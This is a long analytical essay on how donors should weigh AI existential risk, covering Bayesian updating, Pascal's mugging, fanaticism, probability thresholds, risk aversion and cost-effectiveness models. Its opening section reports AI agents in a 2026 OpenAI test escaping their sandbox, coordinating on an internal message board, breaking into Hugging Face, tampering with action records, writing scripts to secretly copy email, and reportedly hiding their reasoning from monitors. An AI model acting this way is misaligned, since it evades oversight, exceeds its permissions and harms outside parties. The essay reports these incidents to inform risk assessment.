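OpenAI had several chances to stop the July attack. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

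OpenAI then paused some training of models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning during training and tests in which its most capable models have access to tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. In late September it again paused training on its most capable models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

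An optimist can see these incidents as the warning shots that Carlsmith described, followed by the correction that optimists predict. The agents made clumsy and visible attempts, the damage was limited, and a company gave up time and money to fix the problem. The incidents also give people failures to study before the first serious takeover attempt, an opportunity missing from the earlier example of learning from failed takeovers.

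A pessimist can point to the same dates. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to go from the first sighting to a shutdown, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The second pause also suggests that the first repairs were not enough. By the end of November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz found it prone to cheating and to drifting away from what users wanted.

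The optimistic reading also depends on agents continuing to reveal their plans. In July they tampered with records of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. Business Standard relays claims from unnamed sources that some newer internal models conceal their reasoning. If that is true, the monitoring central to OpenAI's response will become less useful as models improve.

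Safety training can have side effects too. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*.

On balance, the record supports the view that companies will correct failures that have become public, but it gives much less support to the hope that they will act on early signs.

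### Developers' own ratings of the risk

AI companies publish assessments of how dangerous their systems are, which donors might use instead of surveys. METR (2026) reviewed part of one such assessment, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration in AI research.

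Outside reviews also depend on the companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version of its November report, citing commercial confidentiality. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Readers therefore have to take more on trust than they should, though this does not make the findings false.

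These assessments cover whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether AI is speeding up research. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe also depends on what other developers, governments and later models do, so even a perfect rating would not give a donor a value for *p*.

### How far the evidence should move a credence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were three times as likely in a world where AI goes on to cause an existential catastrophe as in one where it does not, the odds triple to 3 to 19, which is about 14%. The table applies the same calculation to other starting credences and strengths of evidence.

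| Starting credence | Evidence 1.5 times likelier | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> |

The factor of three is only an illustration. A worrier might say there was a 90% chance that agents would knowingly break out of tests in the dangerous world and a 30% chance in the safe one, which gives a ratio of three. A sceptic might answer that AI systems have cheated in training for at least a decade, so such incidents were 75% likely even in the safe world, which lowers the ratio to 1.2.

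The calculation should also include the companies' response. If pauses and a cancelled release were 80% likely in the safe world and 50% likely in the dangerous one, the worrier's factor of three would fall to about 1.9, which would raise a probability of 5% to about 9%.

Evidence about a single premise changes the overall risk estimate by less than it changes the probability of that premise. The earlier sceptical estimate put the chance that aligned agents are much harder to build at 20%, and the overall risk at 0.4%. Evidence that tripled the odds of that premise would raise its probability to 43%, but the overall risk to only about 0.9%.

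People who accept the same evidence can still end up far apart. When the evidence triples everyone's odds, the ratio between any two people's odds stays the same, and the gap in percentage points can widen. Someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 0.1% are 4.9 points apart before the update and about 13 points apart after it.

People who were already worried may also feel that they have learned little. Mowshowitz wrote that he made only minor updates after METR's November findings because he had already made the major ones. For someone who starts at 80%, even evidence that triples the odds raises the credence only to 92%.

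Raising someone's probability from 10<sup>-8</sup> to above 1% would take about thirteen independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely in the dangerous world. Thirteen incidents would not be enough if they all came from similar models trained in similar ways. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as much closer to one observation than to 700, because they shared a message board and nearly all ran on the same model.

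## Whether small probabilities should be treated as zero

A donor could consider all of this evidence and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in 100 million. For someone who maximises expected value, that low probability alone is not a reason to ignore the risk. If the catastrophe would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, an illustrative figure, the expected loss is still 100 million lives. Many people feel that this reasoning is mistaken somewhere and that such a small probability should count as zero. In the earlier formula, that means leaving *p* unchanged and setting the decision weight *w* to zero.

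In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) puts numbers on the earlier example of a stranger who claims magical powers and wants your wallet. Here the stranger is an unarmed mugger, and his target is the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who wants as many happy days as possible and doesn't mind risk. The money in Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>-16</sup>). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days and give up only one. Since the promised reward is finite, he can't reject the deal by refusing to calculate with infinite rewards.

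Perhaps Pascal should have believed the mugger less as the promise grew. Pascal reasons this way about money earlier in the dialogue, where he gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's credence in a promise of *N* days is proportional to 1/*N*<sup>2</sup>, the expected gain is proportional to 1/*N*, so a bigger promise makes the deal worse.

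This is a good check on anyone who picks an enormous value for *L* first and a modest-looking probability afterwards. It helps less when there are real grounds for the small probability. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action affects it.

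### Fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between charities. You have $2,000, and giving it to a malaria charity will certainly save one life. You could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but if it succeeds, it will allow infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

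The principle at work, which Wilkinson calls Fanaticism, holds that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is large enough to make an ε chance of *V* better than *v* for certain. The principle therefore doesn't require infinite stakes. If options are ranked by expected value, any *V* above *v*/ε is large enough.

Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, though 1% is not a very small probability. Both groups treated quite different probabilities as the same.

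### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Several philosophers have proposed ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Its recent defenders include Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton.

Smith argues that people have limited time and computing power, so no decision rule can require exact probabilities. By this argument, the rule that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero needs a margin of error, which lets them also ignore outcomes with probabilities slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too, so if people may ignore outcomes with probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes.

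Smith also seems to prefer a threshold that changes with the decision. When a choice has a finite number of possible outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely outcome, so the rule excludes no outcome. A donor could hardly use this version to dismiss AI existential risk.

Monton argues that people live only once, and that a lifetime is too short for very unlikely gambles to pay off. Monton is answering a common defence of expected value: if you repeat a gamble often enough, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Wilkinson grants that this answer has some force when the gamble concerns your own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, who between them may make enough gambles for some to succeed. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all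 but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of choices.

Repeated choices also make it hard to set the threshold. Suppose wearing a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving your life on any one journey. With a threshold of one in a million, you would never wear one. Yet over 50,000 journeys the belt has about a 0.5% chance of saving you, which is well worth the trouble. You could apply the threshold to all the journeys together instead of to each one, but then you need a rule for which choices to group.

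Dividing outcomes more finely causes the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a one-half chance of ten more happy years. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and someone who ignored them all would see no value in the offer. Similarly, a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 averages about one in a million per day. A donor who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would dismiss the risk if they assessed each day separately, even though the total risk is far above that threshold.

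Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which lists the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into smaller pieces no longer matters, because the rule depends on the chance of something that bad or worse. But it still gives strange results near the threshold. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives, with a probability just below the threshold, would be no better than a chance of creating one life with a probability just above it.

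Treating probabilities below a threshold as zero doesn't eliminate long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a prize still beats any certain finite reward, provided the prize is large enough relative to that reward. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule, including tail discounting, either gives fanatical advice or leads to circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't avoid this problem.

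Rounding small probabilities down to zero also discards information that people would normally want. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes a possibility becomes indifferent to whether its risk is small or much smaller, and to whether the outcome would be bad or far worse. They would also turn down any bet on it. With a threshold of one in a million, a donor who puts the risk of an AI existential catastrophe at one in 2 million would pay nothing to halve it, and would refuse a free ticket that paid out if the catastrophe happened.

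### What it costs to reject or accept fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying, and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works less than once in 10<sup>21</sup> times, so you almost certainly die that night.

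If you accept every swap, you are what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is close to what Wilkinson means by fanatical. If you refuse at some point, you are timid, because no increase in the number of years, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. You could also say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the final ticket is no better than the first, but then you have to give up the principle that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, *A* is better than *C*.

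Timidity can have implausible implications for other choices. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A second ticket is just as likely to win, but a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. The second ticket is surely better. Now suppose we keep improving the ticket in this way, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this ticket is no better than the original, so it must reject at least one change that seemed clearly better.

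The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value there can be. That makes present decisions depend on distant events. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be close to the limit, and then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Wilkinson raises the same objection using the example of ancient Egypt, whose history we should not need to study before deciding whether to buy bednets.

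Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. In the St Petersburg gamble, you have a one-half chance of winning 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. That makes the gamble better than any prize it could give you, so you would give back whatever you won to play again.

A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible but still spend nearly everything looking for it, when they could have built a utopia. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that the chances of gaining and losing infinite value exactly cancel out, and argues that a fanatic would have to act on every tiny imbalance between them.

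You might try to compromise by giving reckless theories only a small credence. Under some common assumptions, this doesn't work. Suppose each moral theory ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function *u<sub>i</sub>*, that your preferences have the same form, and that you always go along with any ranking on which all the theories agree. Then your own utility function must be a weighted sum:

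*u* = α<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>*n*</sub>*u<sub>n</sub>*

All the weights are positive, so if just one of the theories sets no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, and you are reckless. Beckstead and Thomas add that you could take this conclusion as a reason to reject the assumptions.

Every way of avoiding these paradoxes has drawbacks, and many respectable people share a donor's refusal to be fanatical. But that refusal is a weaker reason to ignore AI than it seems, because the paradoxes concern probabilities that can be as small as you like. The surveys gave a range of 0.1% to 20%, and nobody in this debate recommends treating a 3% chance of catastrophe as zero. Petra Kosonen argues that the far future still matters even if people discount small probabilities, according to *Summary*, a digest of her paper on tiny probabilities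 and the far future.

### The programme and the single donation

A threshold can still exclude AI safety if it applies to the chance that a single donor makes a difference. Suppose the risk is 3% and a $1 billion programme removes a thousandth of that risk. The programme has a 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> chance of changing the outcome, or about 1 in 33,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation to the programme has a 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> chance. A threshold of 10<sup>-9</sup> would therefore exclude the donation but not the programme.

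If 100,000 donors each consider giving $10,000 and all apply this threshold, the programme gets nothing, even though they all think it is worth funding. A gift of more than about $33,000 is above the threshold, so four of these donors could pass it by pooling their money before deciding. It's hard to believe that whether a donation has any value depends on whether the donors pool their money first.

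Tail discounting avoids this result because it applies to the ways the world might turn out. The probability of a catastrophe is about 3% with or without the donation, which is too high for a catastrophe to fall in the ignored tail, so the donation keeps essentially its full expected value.

People often make small contributions to big projects. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page on *Pascal's mugging* compares work of this kind with voting, which few people regard as a case of Pascal's mugging. A voter with a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election may still have a good reason to vote if the result affects millions of people.

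The stakes needn't be astronomical either. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the $10,000 saves 2.4 lives in expectation (8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup>). At $3,000 a life, the malaria charity saves 3.3. The charity saves more, but by a modest margin, and we can reach that result without treating a small probability as zero.

Thinking about the whole group only partly answers Monton. There is only one future to save, and even the full $1 billion will probably make no difference to it. Humanity would need to take about 23,000 independent gambles as good as this programme to have an even chance of at least one success. It may well take that many across all its problems, but AI safety donors alone won't. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of having helped therefore still has a reason to prefer bednets, but that reason concerns *w* and doesn't change the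 3% risk from AI.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

A donor can dislike long shots without adopting a threshold below which probabilities count as zero. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes three attitudes. People may want above all to avoid the worst outcomes, they may want to be confident that their own action makes a difference, or they may dislike gambles whose probabilities they don't really know.

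Someone who fears the worst outcomes will usually care more about AI safety than an expected value maximiser does. The philosopher Lara Buchak models this attitude with a function that converts the probability of doing well into a decision weight. A simple cautious function squares the probability. A 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe then gets a weight of about 94%, so the catastrophe counts as if it were nearly 6% likely instead of 3%. The $1 billion programme raises the chance of survival by 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and the weight by 5.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, so it is almost twice as valuable as it would be to an expected value maximiser.

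That result assumes that the catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. A donor who is more afraid of a future full of suffering might draw the opposite conclusion about preventing extinction, because that future could come about only if somebody survives.

Wanting to make a difference has a strong effect in the opposite direction. Applying the same squaring to the chance that the programme changes the outcome reduces 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>-10</sup>. The programme keeps only about 1/33,000 of its value, while a charity that is almost certain to save lives keeps nearly all of its value. Splitting the money between donors reduces the programme's value further, because 100,000 separate donations would together be worth only a hundred-thousandth as much as the same money given by one person.

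This is an odd way to judge what is good for the world, since the people in danger don't care whose money saved them. But the alternatives aren't obviously better. A commenter on a forum post, *concerns with difference making risk aversion*, notes that maximising expected utility is fanatical if utility has no upper limit. If there is a limit, what you should do can depend on things you can't change.

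Dislike of unknown probabilities can lower or raise the value a donor puts on the programme, depending on where the donor applies it. Rethink Priorities describes methods that penalise an action when its probabilities are mostly guesswork and the result is sensitive to them. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, the programme reduces it by between 10<sup>-6</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. A donor who is cautious about the programme's effect uses the lowest figure, 10<sup>-6</sup>, which is 30 times lower than the figure for a 3% risk. If the donor is instead cautious about the state of the world and assumes the highest risk, 20%, the programme is nearly seven times as valuable as it would be at 3%.

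Risk aversion doesn't justify giving AI risk zero weight until the donor explains which risk they mean. Attitudes to risk can reorder published rankings of causes by changing how much a probability counts, but they don't show that the probability is small.

### When nobody knows whether the work helps

Safety work might also make things worse. It could help companies build more capable systems sooner, or reassure people who ought to stay worried. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we can't tell whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. Someone who is clueless about safety work may put its value at zero because they don't know whether the true value is positive or negative.

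An expected effect of zero means that the possible benefits and harms exactly balance. A clueless person has no more evidence for this than for a small benefit or a small harm. An imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single one, describes their position better. They might think that $1 billion could do anything from lowering the risk by 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to raising it by 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

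A slight improvement to the project can distinguish believing that its effect is zero from being clueless about its effect. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10<sup>12</sup> lives, and a new safeguard lowers its probability by 10<sup>-6</sup> whatever the programme's other effects. The safeguard would save a million lives in expectation, while spending the $1 billion on bednets would save about 333,000 if the cost per life stayed at $3,000. Someone who believed the original effect was zero should now switch to AI safety, but someone who was clueless would still be unsure, because their range still runs from a benefit of 3.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> to a harm of 1.9 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

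The stakes determine whether replacing the range with zero is harmless. The table compares the original programme with $1 billion spent on bednets.

| Lives lost in a catastrophe | AI safety programme, worst to best | Bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 160,000 lost to 240,000 saved | 333,000 saved |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 20 million lost to 30 million saved | 333,000 saved |

With 8 billion lives at stake, bednets do better than AI risk work across the whole range, so treating the small probability as zero gives the right ranking. With 10<sup>12</sup> at stake, the range includes results far better and far worse than bednets, so there is no definite ranking. Treating the probability as zero would still put bednets first, which would suggest much more confidence than the model's user has.

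A range that wide gives little guidance. Beckstead and Thomas report the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's worry that when probabilities are imprecise and the stakes are very high, almost any option becomes permissible. The same problem applies to bednets, because saving lives changes economies, populations and politics, and any of these might slightly affect the risk from AI. If $1 billion of bednets moved that risk by one in a million in an unknown direction, the effect at the higher stakes would be a million lives gained or lost, three times the number saved from malaria. A donor who ignores AI safety because its probabilities are imprecise, but counts only the direct benefits of bednets, is applying the doubt to only one of the two options.

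Doubt about whether a project will backfire belongs in *r*, which can be a range that extends below zero. Setting *p* to zero instead would also assign no value to any other way of reducing the risk, including projects much less likely to do harm.

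## How cause rankings change in cost-effectiveness models

A credence in AI catastrophe affects a ranking only through the other numbers in the model. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work would remove a thousandth of the risk, a catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people alive today, and a good health charity saves a life for every $5,000. With $1 billion, the charity saves 200,000 lives and the safety work saves 8 million × *p* in expectation. They do equal good when

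*p*\* = 200,000 / 8,000,000 = 2.5%

These are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. If the charity saves a life for $3,000, as in the earlier examples, the break-even probability is 4.2%.

Other changes move the break-even risk much further. If a hundred times as many lives are at stake, it falls to 0.025%. If the comparison cause does ten times as much good per dollar as the health charity, it rises to 25%, which is higher than most survey answers. If a donor puts the risk at 10<sup>-8</sup>, AI safety matches the health charity only if at least 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives are at stake, about 2.5 million times the present population.

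For a donor who counts only people now alive, a credence of 0.1% amounts to a near-zero weight, because the health charity ranks above AI safety whether the donor enters 0.1% or zero. If the donor counts a hundred times as many lives, the same credence makes AI safety four times as cost-effective as the charity.

### Counting only the next few generations

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested whether existential risk work could compete with other causes without appealing to the far future. She gave equal value to everyone living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until her great-great-grandchildren would die, and no value to anyone after that. She assumed that population and quality of life would stay close to today's levels or rise slightly.

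Duffy considered twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect (20% or 90%), the chance that an effect is good (55% or 90%), the harm if it backfires and the reduction in risk if it works. The table groups them by how plausible she found them. The last column, which is not from Duffy, gives the AI risk that would produce each reduction if, as before, $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk.

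| Scenarios | Duffy's judgement | Expected reduction, in basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 | AI risk required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Extremely plausible | 0.2–0.3 | 13–47 | 2–3% |
| 3–5 | Plausible, less conservative | 0.8–1.6 | 88–200 | 8–16% |
| 6–9 | Possible, not conservative | 3.2–7.2 | 374–844 | 32–72% |
| 10–12 | Implausible | 55–567 | 6,320–67,125 | Over 100% |

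Someone who puts AI existential risk at 0.1% must believe that $1 billion would eliminate 72% of it to arrive at scenario 7's reduction of 7.2 basis points.

For comparison, Duffy estimated that bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation avert 19 DALYs per $1,000. The estimate for corporate campaigns to get hens out of cages is 73 if a sentient hen's welfare range is 1% to 4% of a human's, and 1,132 under Rethink Priorities' own estimates, which average 29%. The estimate for a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms ranges from 18.5 to 1,471, depending on the welfare range assumed for shrimps. Stunning shrimps before slaughter does much less good, between 0.5 and 38, because slaughter is brief while bad water lasts for much of a shrimp's life.

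In most of Duffy's scenarios, removing one basis point of existential risk per $1 billion is worth about 118 DALYs per $1,000. Bednets are therefore as cost-effective as a project that removes 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. If $1 billion removes a thousandth of AI risk, the two break even when that risk is 1.6%, not far from the 2.5% in the simpler example. The break-even risk against the hen project is 6.2% at the low welfare range and 96% at the higher one. Against the shrimp project at the higher range, it exceeds 100%, so the AI project would be less cost-effective even if catastrophe were certain.

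Duffy called two causes competitive unless one was at least ten times as good as the other. By that standard, bednets are competitive with scenarios 1 to 3. Her estimates also cover existential risk in general and include some benefit from preventing smaller catastrophes, so they apply only loosely to AI risk.

### The same projects under different attitudes to risk

Duffy then scored every option for donors with different kinds of risk aversion. A score of 2 in the table means 100 units of value per $1,000, a score of 3 means 1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The column for donors who want their own money to make a difference has two scores because she used two models for them.

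| Option | Risk-neutral | Wants to make a difference | Strongly dislikes unclear probabilities | Wants to avoid the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 7 | 2.9 | −1.2 / 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 9 | 2.9 | −2.7 / −2.7 | −2.6 | 2.1 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 / 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Scenario 1 | 1.1 | −0.9 / −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Hens, higher welfare range | 3.1 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Hens, low welfare range | 1.9 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
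| Shrimp ammonia, higher range | 3.2 | 2.5 / 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Shrimp ammonia, low range | 1.3 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Bednets | 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Without the three implausible scenarios, animal work ranks first or ties for first under every attitude if the higher welfare ranges are right. Shrimp work ranks first for the risk-neutral donor and hen work for the others, though scenario 7 ties with hen work for a donor who dislikes unclear probabilities. At the low ranges, scenario 7 ranks first except under one of the two difference-making models, which puts hen work first and bednets second.

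Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but a donor could reasonably fund one and oppose the other. Scenario 7 has a 90% chance of having an effect and, if it does, a 90% chance that the effect is good. Scenario 9 will probably have no effect, and if it has one, there is a 45% chance that it is harmful. Even a slight wish to make a difference makes the value of scenario 9 negative. The ranking here depends on the project's reliability, and two donors with the same *p* can disagree completely about it.

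Duffy writes that wanting to avoid the worst outcomes makes existential risk work look better relative to other causes, as the theory would suggest. But in her scores, scenario 7's advantage over bednets shrinks from about 44-fold to about sixfold at the moderate level of this aversion shown in the table. That column is therefore hard to interpret and is weak evidence in either direction.

### Present lives and the price governments pay

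Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a rougher estimate that counts only people alive today. Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities gives his range as $125 to $1,250 for each life that existential risk work saves in the short term. With 8 billion lives at stake, that range implies that $1 billion reduces the risk by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. If the total AI risk were only 0.1%, $1 billion would remove between a tenth of it and all of it.

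Lifland estimated that the danger was high. He belongs to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who in 2022 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. But according to Future Matters, a newsletter about influencing the long-term future, he found that AI safety work saved only about as many present-life equivalents per dollar as animal welfare work. He concluded that ranking existential risk clearly first may require caring about future people. A commenter added that the best projects will become less cost-effective as more money enters the field.

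Governments can justify the work more easily because they already pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for these three risks gives a total of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant.

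Shulman and Thornley propose a decade of measures costing less than $400 billion, which they expect to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount it at 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count for nothing.

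The package would not pass a donor's test so easily. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, which is sixteen times what it costs to save a life through the health charity. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, and some measures in the package are surely more cost-effective than the average. Even so, a policy that is an excellent use of American taxes can be a poor use of a donation that could go to fighting malaria.

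Most of the package would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the same valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord puts AI risk at 10% for the century, or about 1% a decade, so the money would have to remove only 0.15% of the decade's risk. If the century's AI risk is 0.1%, the money would have to remove about 15% of the decade's risk, which is much harder to believe. If the risk over the decade is 10<sup>-8</sup>, eliminating all of it would be worth about $6.5 million to Americans. Government spending on AI can therefore be justified without counting benefits to the far future, but only if the probability of catastrophe is well above zero.

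### A thousand years or more

In 2023, Rethink Priorities also released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a general tool for comparing causes. One part compares projects that help directly, and another assesses research that might improve them. The model expresses every result in DALY equivalents per $1,000. For health charities, it takes estimates from evaluators such as GiveWell and adds a margin of uncertainty. For animal projects, it uses the number of animals affected, how much their lives improve and the project's cost, then adjusts for the chance that the animals are sentient and for their welfare range.

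Modelling existential risk requires more inputs. The user enters a yearly chance of extinction for each future period and the proportion of that risk a project removes. The model also includes a chance that the project does nothing and a chance that it backfires. The default chance of backfiring is substantial for AI projects. The project's effect on risk lasts only a few decades. Because a project removes a proportion of the risk, it has nothing to remove if the yearly risk is zero.

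By default, the model stops counting after 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. If the population stays at 8 billion and each person lives for 80 years, that period contains 100 billion lives, and the break-even probability in the opening example falls from 2.5% to 0.2%. Commenters on the version that Rethink Priorities posted to the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the 1,000-year limit. One thought it was far too short for anyone who values the long-term future and several times too long for someone who wants only the common-sense case. A developer replied that the team had disagreed and compromised.

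If the user extends the period, humanity starts to spread through space in the model, and the result depends mostly on how fast it expands and how long it lasts. Rethink Priorities found that including a possibility of fast expansion makes existential risk work look extremely good, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion is. One commenter wanted the model to treat survival as worth 10<sup>70</sup> happy lives. Another pointed out that a population of 10 billion would have to survive for 10<sup>60</sup> centuries to produce that many, though a growing population would need less time.

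These long-run results are also very hard to compute. The model draws 150,000 random samples from the user's inputs and simulates whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires in each. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether humanity survives. About 86% of runs will contain no sample in which that happens. When a run does contain one, that single good or bad outcome determines the average. Rethink Priorities reports that the estimated expected value switches between positive and negative from run to run and stabilises only after billions of samples.

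The model has other limits that more samples would not fix. It draws each input independently, but some may be correlated. If projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have colonised space quickly, safety work could have an enormous negative value. Rethink Priorities also warns that a probability distribution can give people false confidence about things they know nothing about, and that the model leaves out projects such as improving institutions. It recommends treating the results as one piece of evidence and not as conclusive.

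### Why a high risk can make prevention less valuable

Ord, Thorstad and a third researcher, Adamczewski, studied a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the chance of extinction in each century is always *R*. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v* × (1 − *R*) / *R*

Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *R*. Survival brings this century's value and then the rest of the future, *v* + *V*, which equals *v* / *R*. The gain is therefore

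*f* × *R* × *v* / *R* = *f* × *v*

The size of the risk, *R*, cancels out in this model because a larger *R* means safety work can remove more risk but has a shorter future to protect. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth only one extra century.

If AI contributes *p* to the total risk *R*, removing a fraction *f* of the AI risk gains *f* × *v* × *p* / *R*, so the gain is proportional to AI's share of the total. Suppose the background risk from everything else is 5% a century. AI's share is then 67% if its risk is 10%, 17% if it is 1% and 2% if it is 0.1%. Raising *p* a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, therefore makes the work only 34 times as valuable. Thorstad has criticised published estimates for leaving out background risk, which makes protection against a single danger look more valuable than it is.

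The cancellation depends on the same danger returning every century, but under the time of perils hypothesis, later centuries are much safer. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to this and several other patterns of risk and growth. In one example, humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction over the next century and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of the present world.

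He also estimated the value of a more realistic project that removes 0.01% of extinction risk for five years. The table gives some of the results, again in years of the present world.

| Later risk | Constant value | Value grows with the square of time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 |
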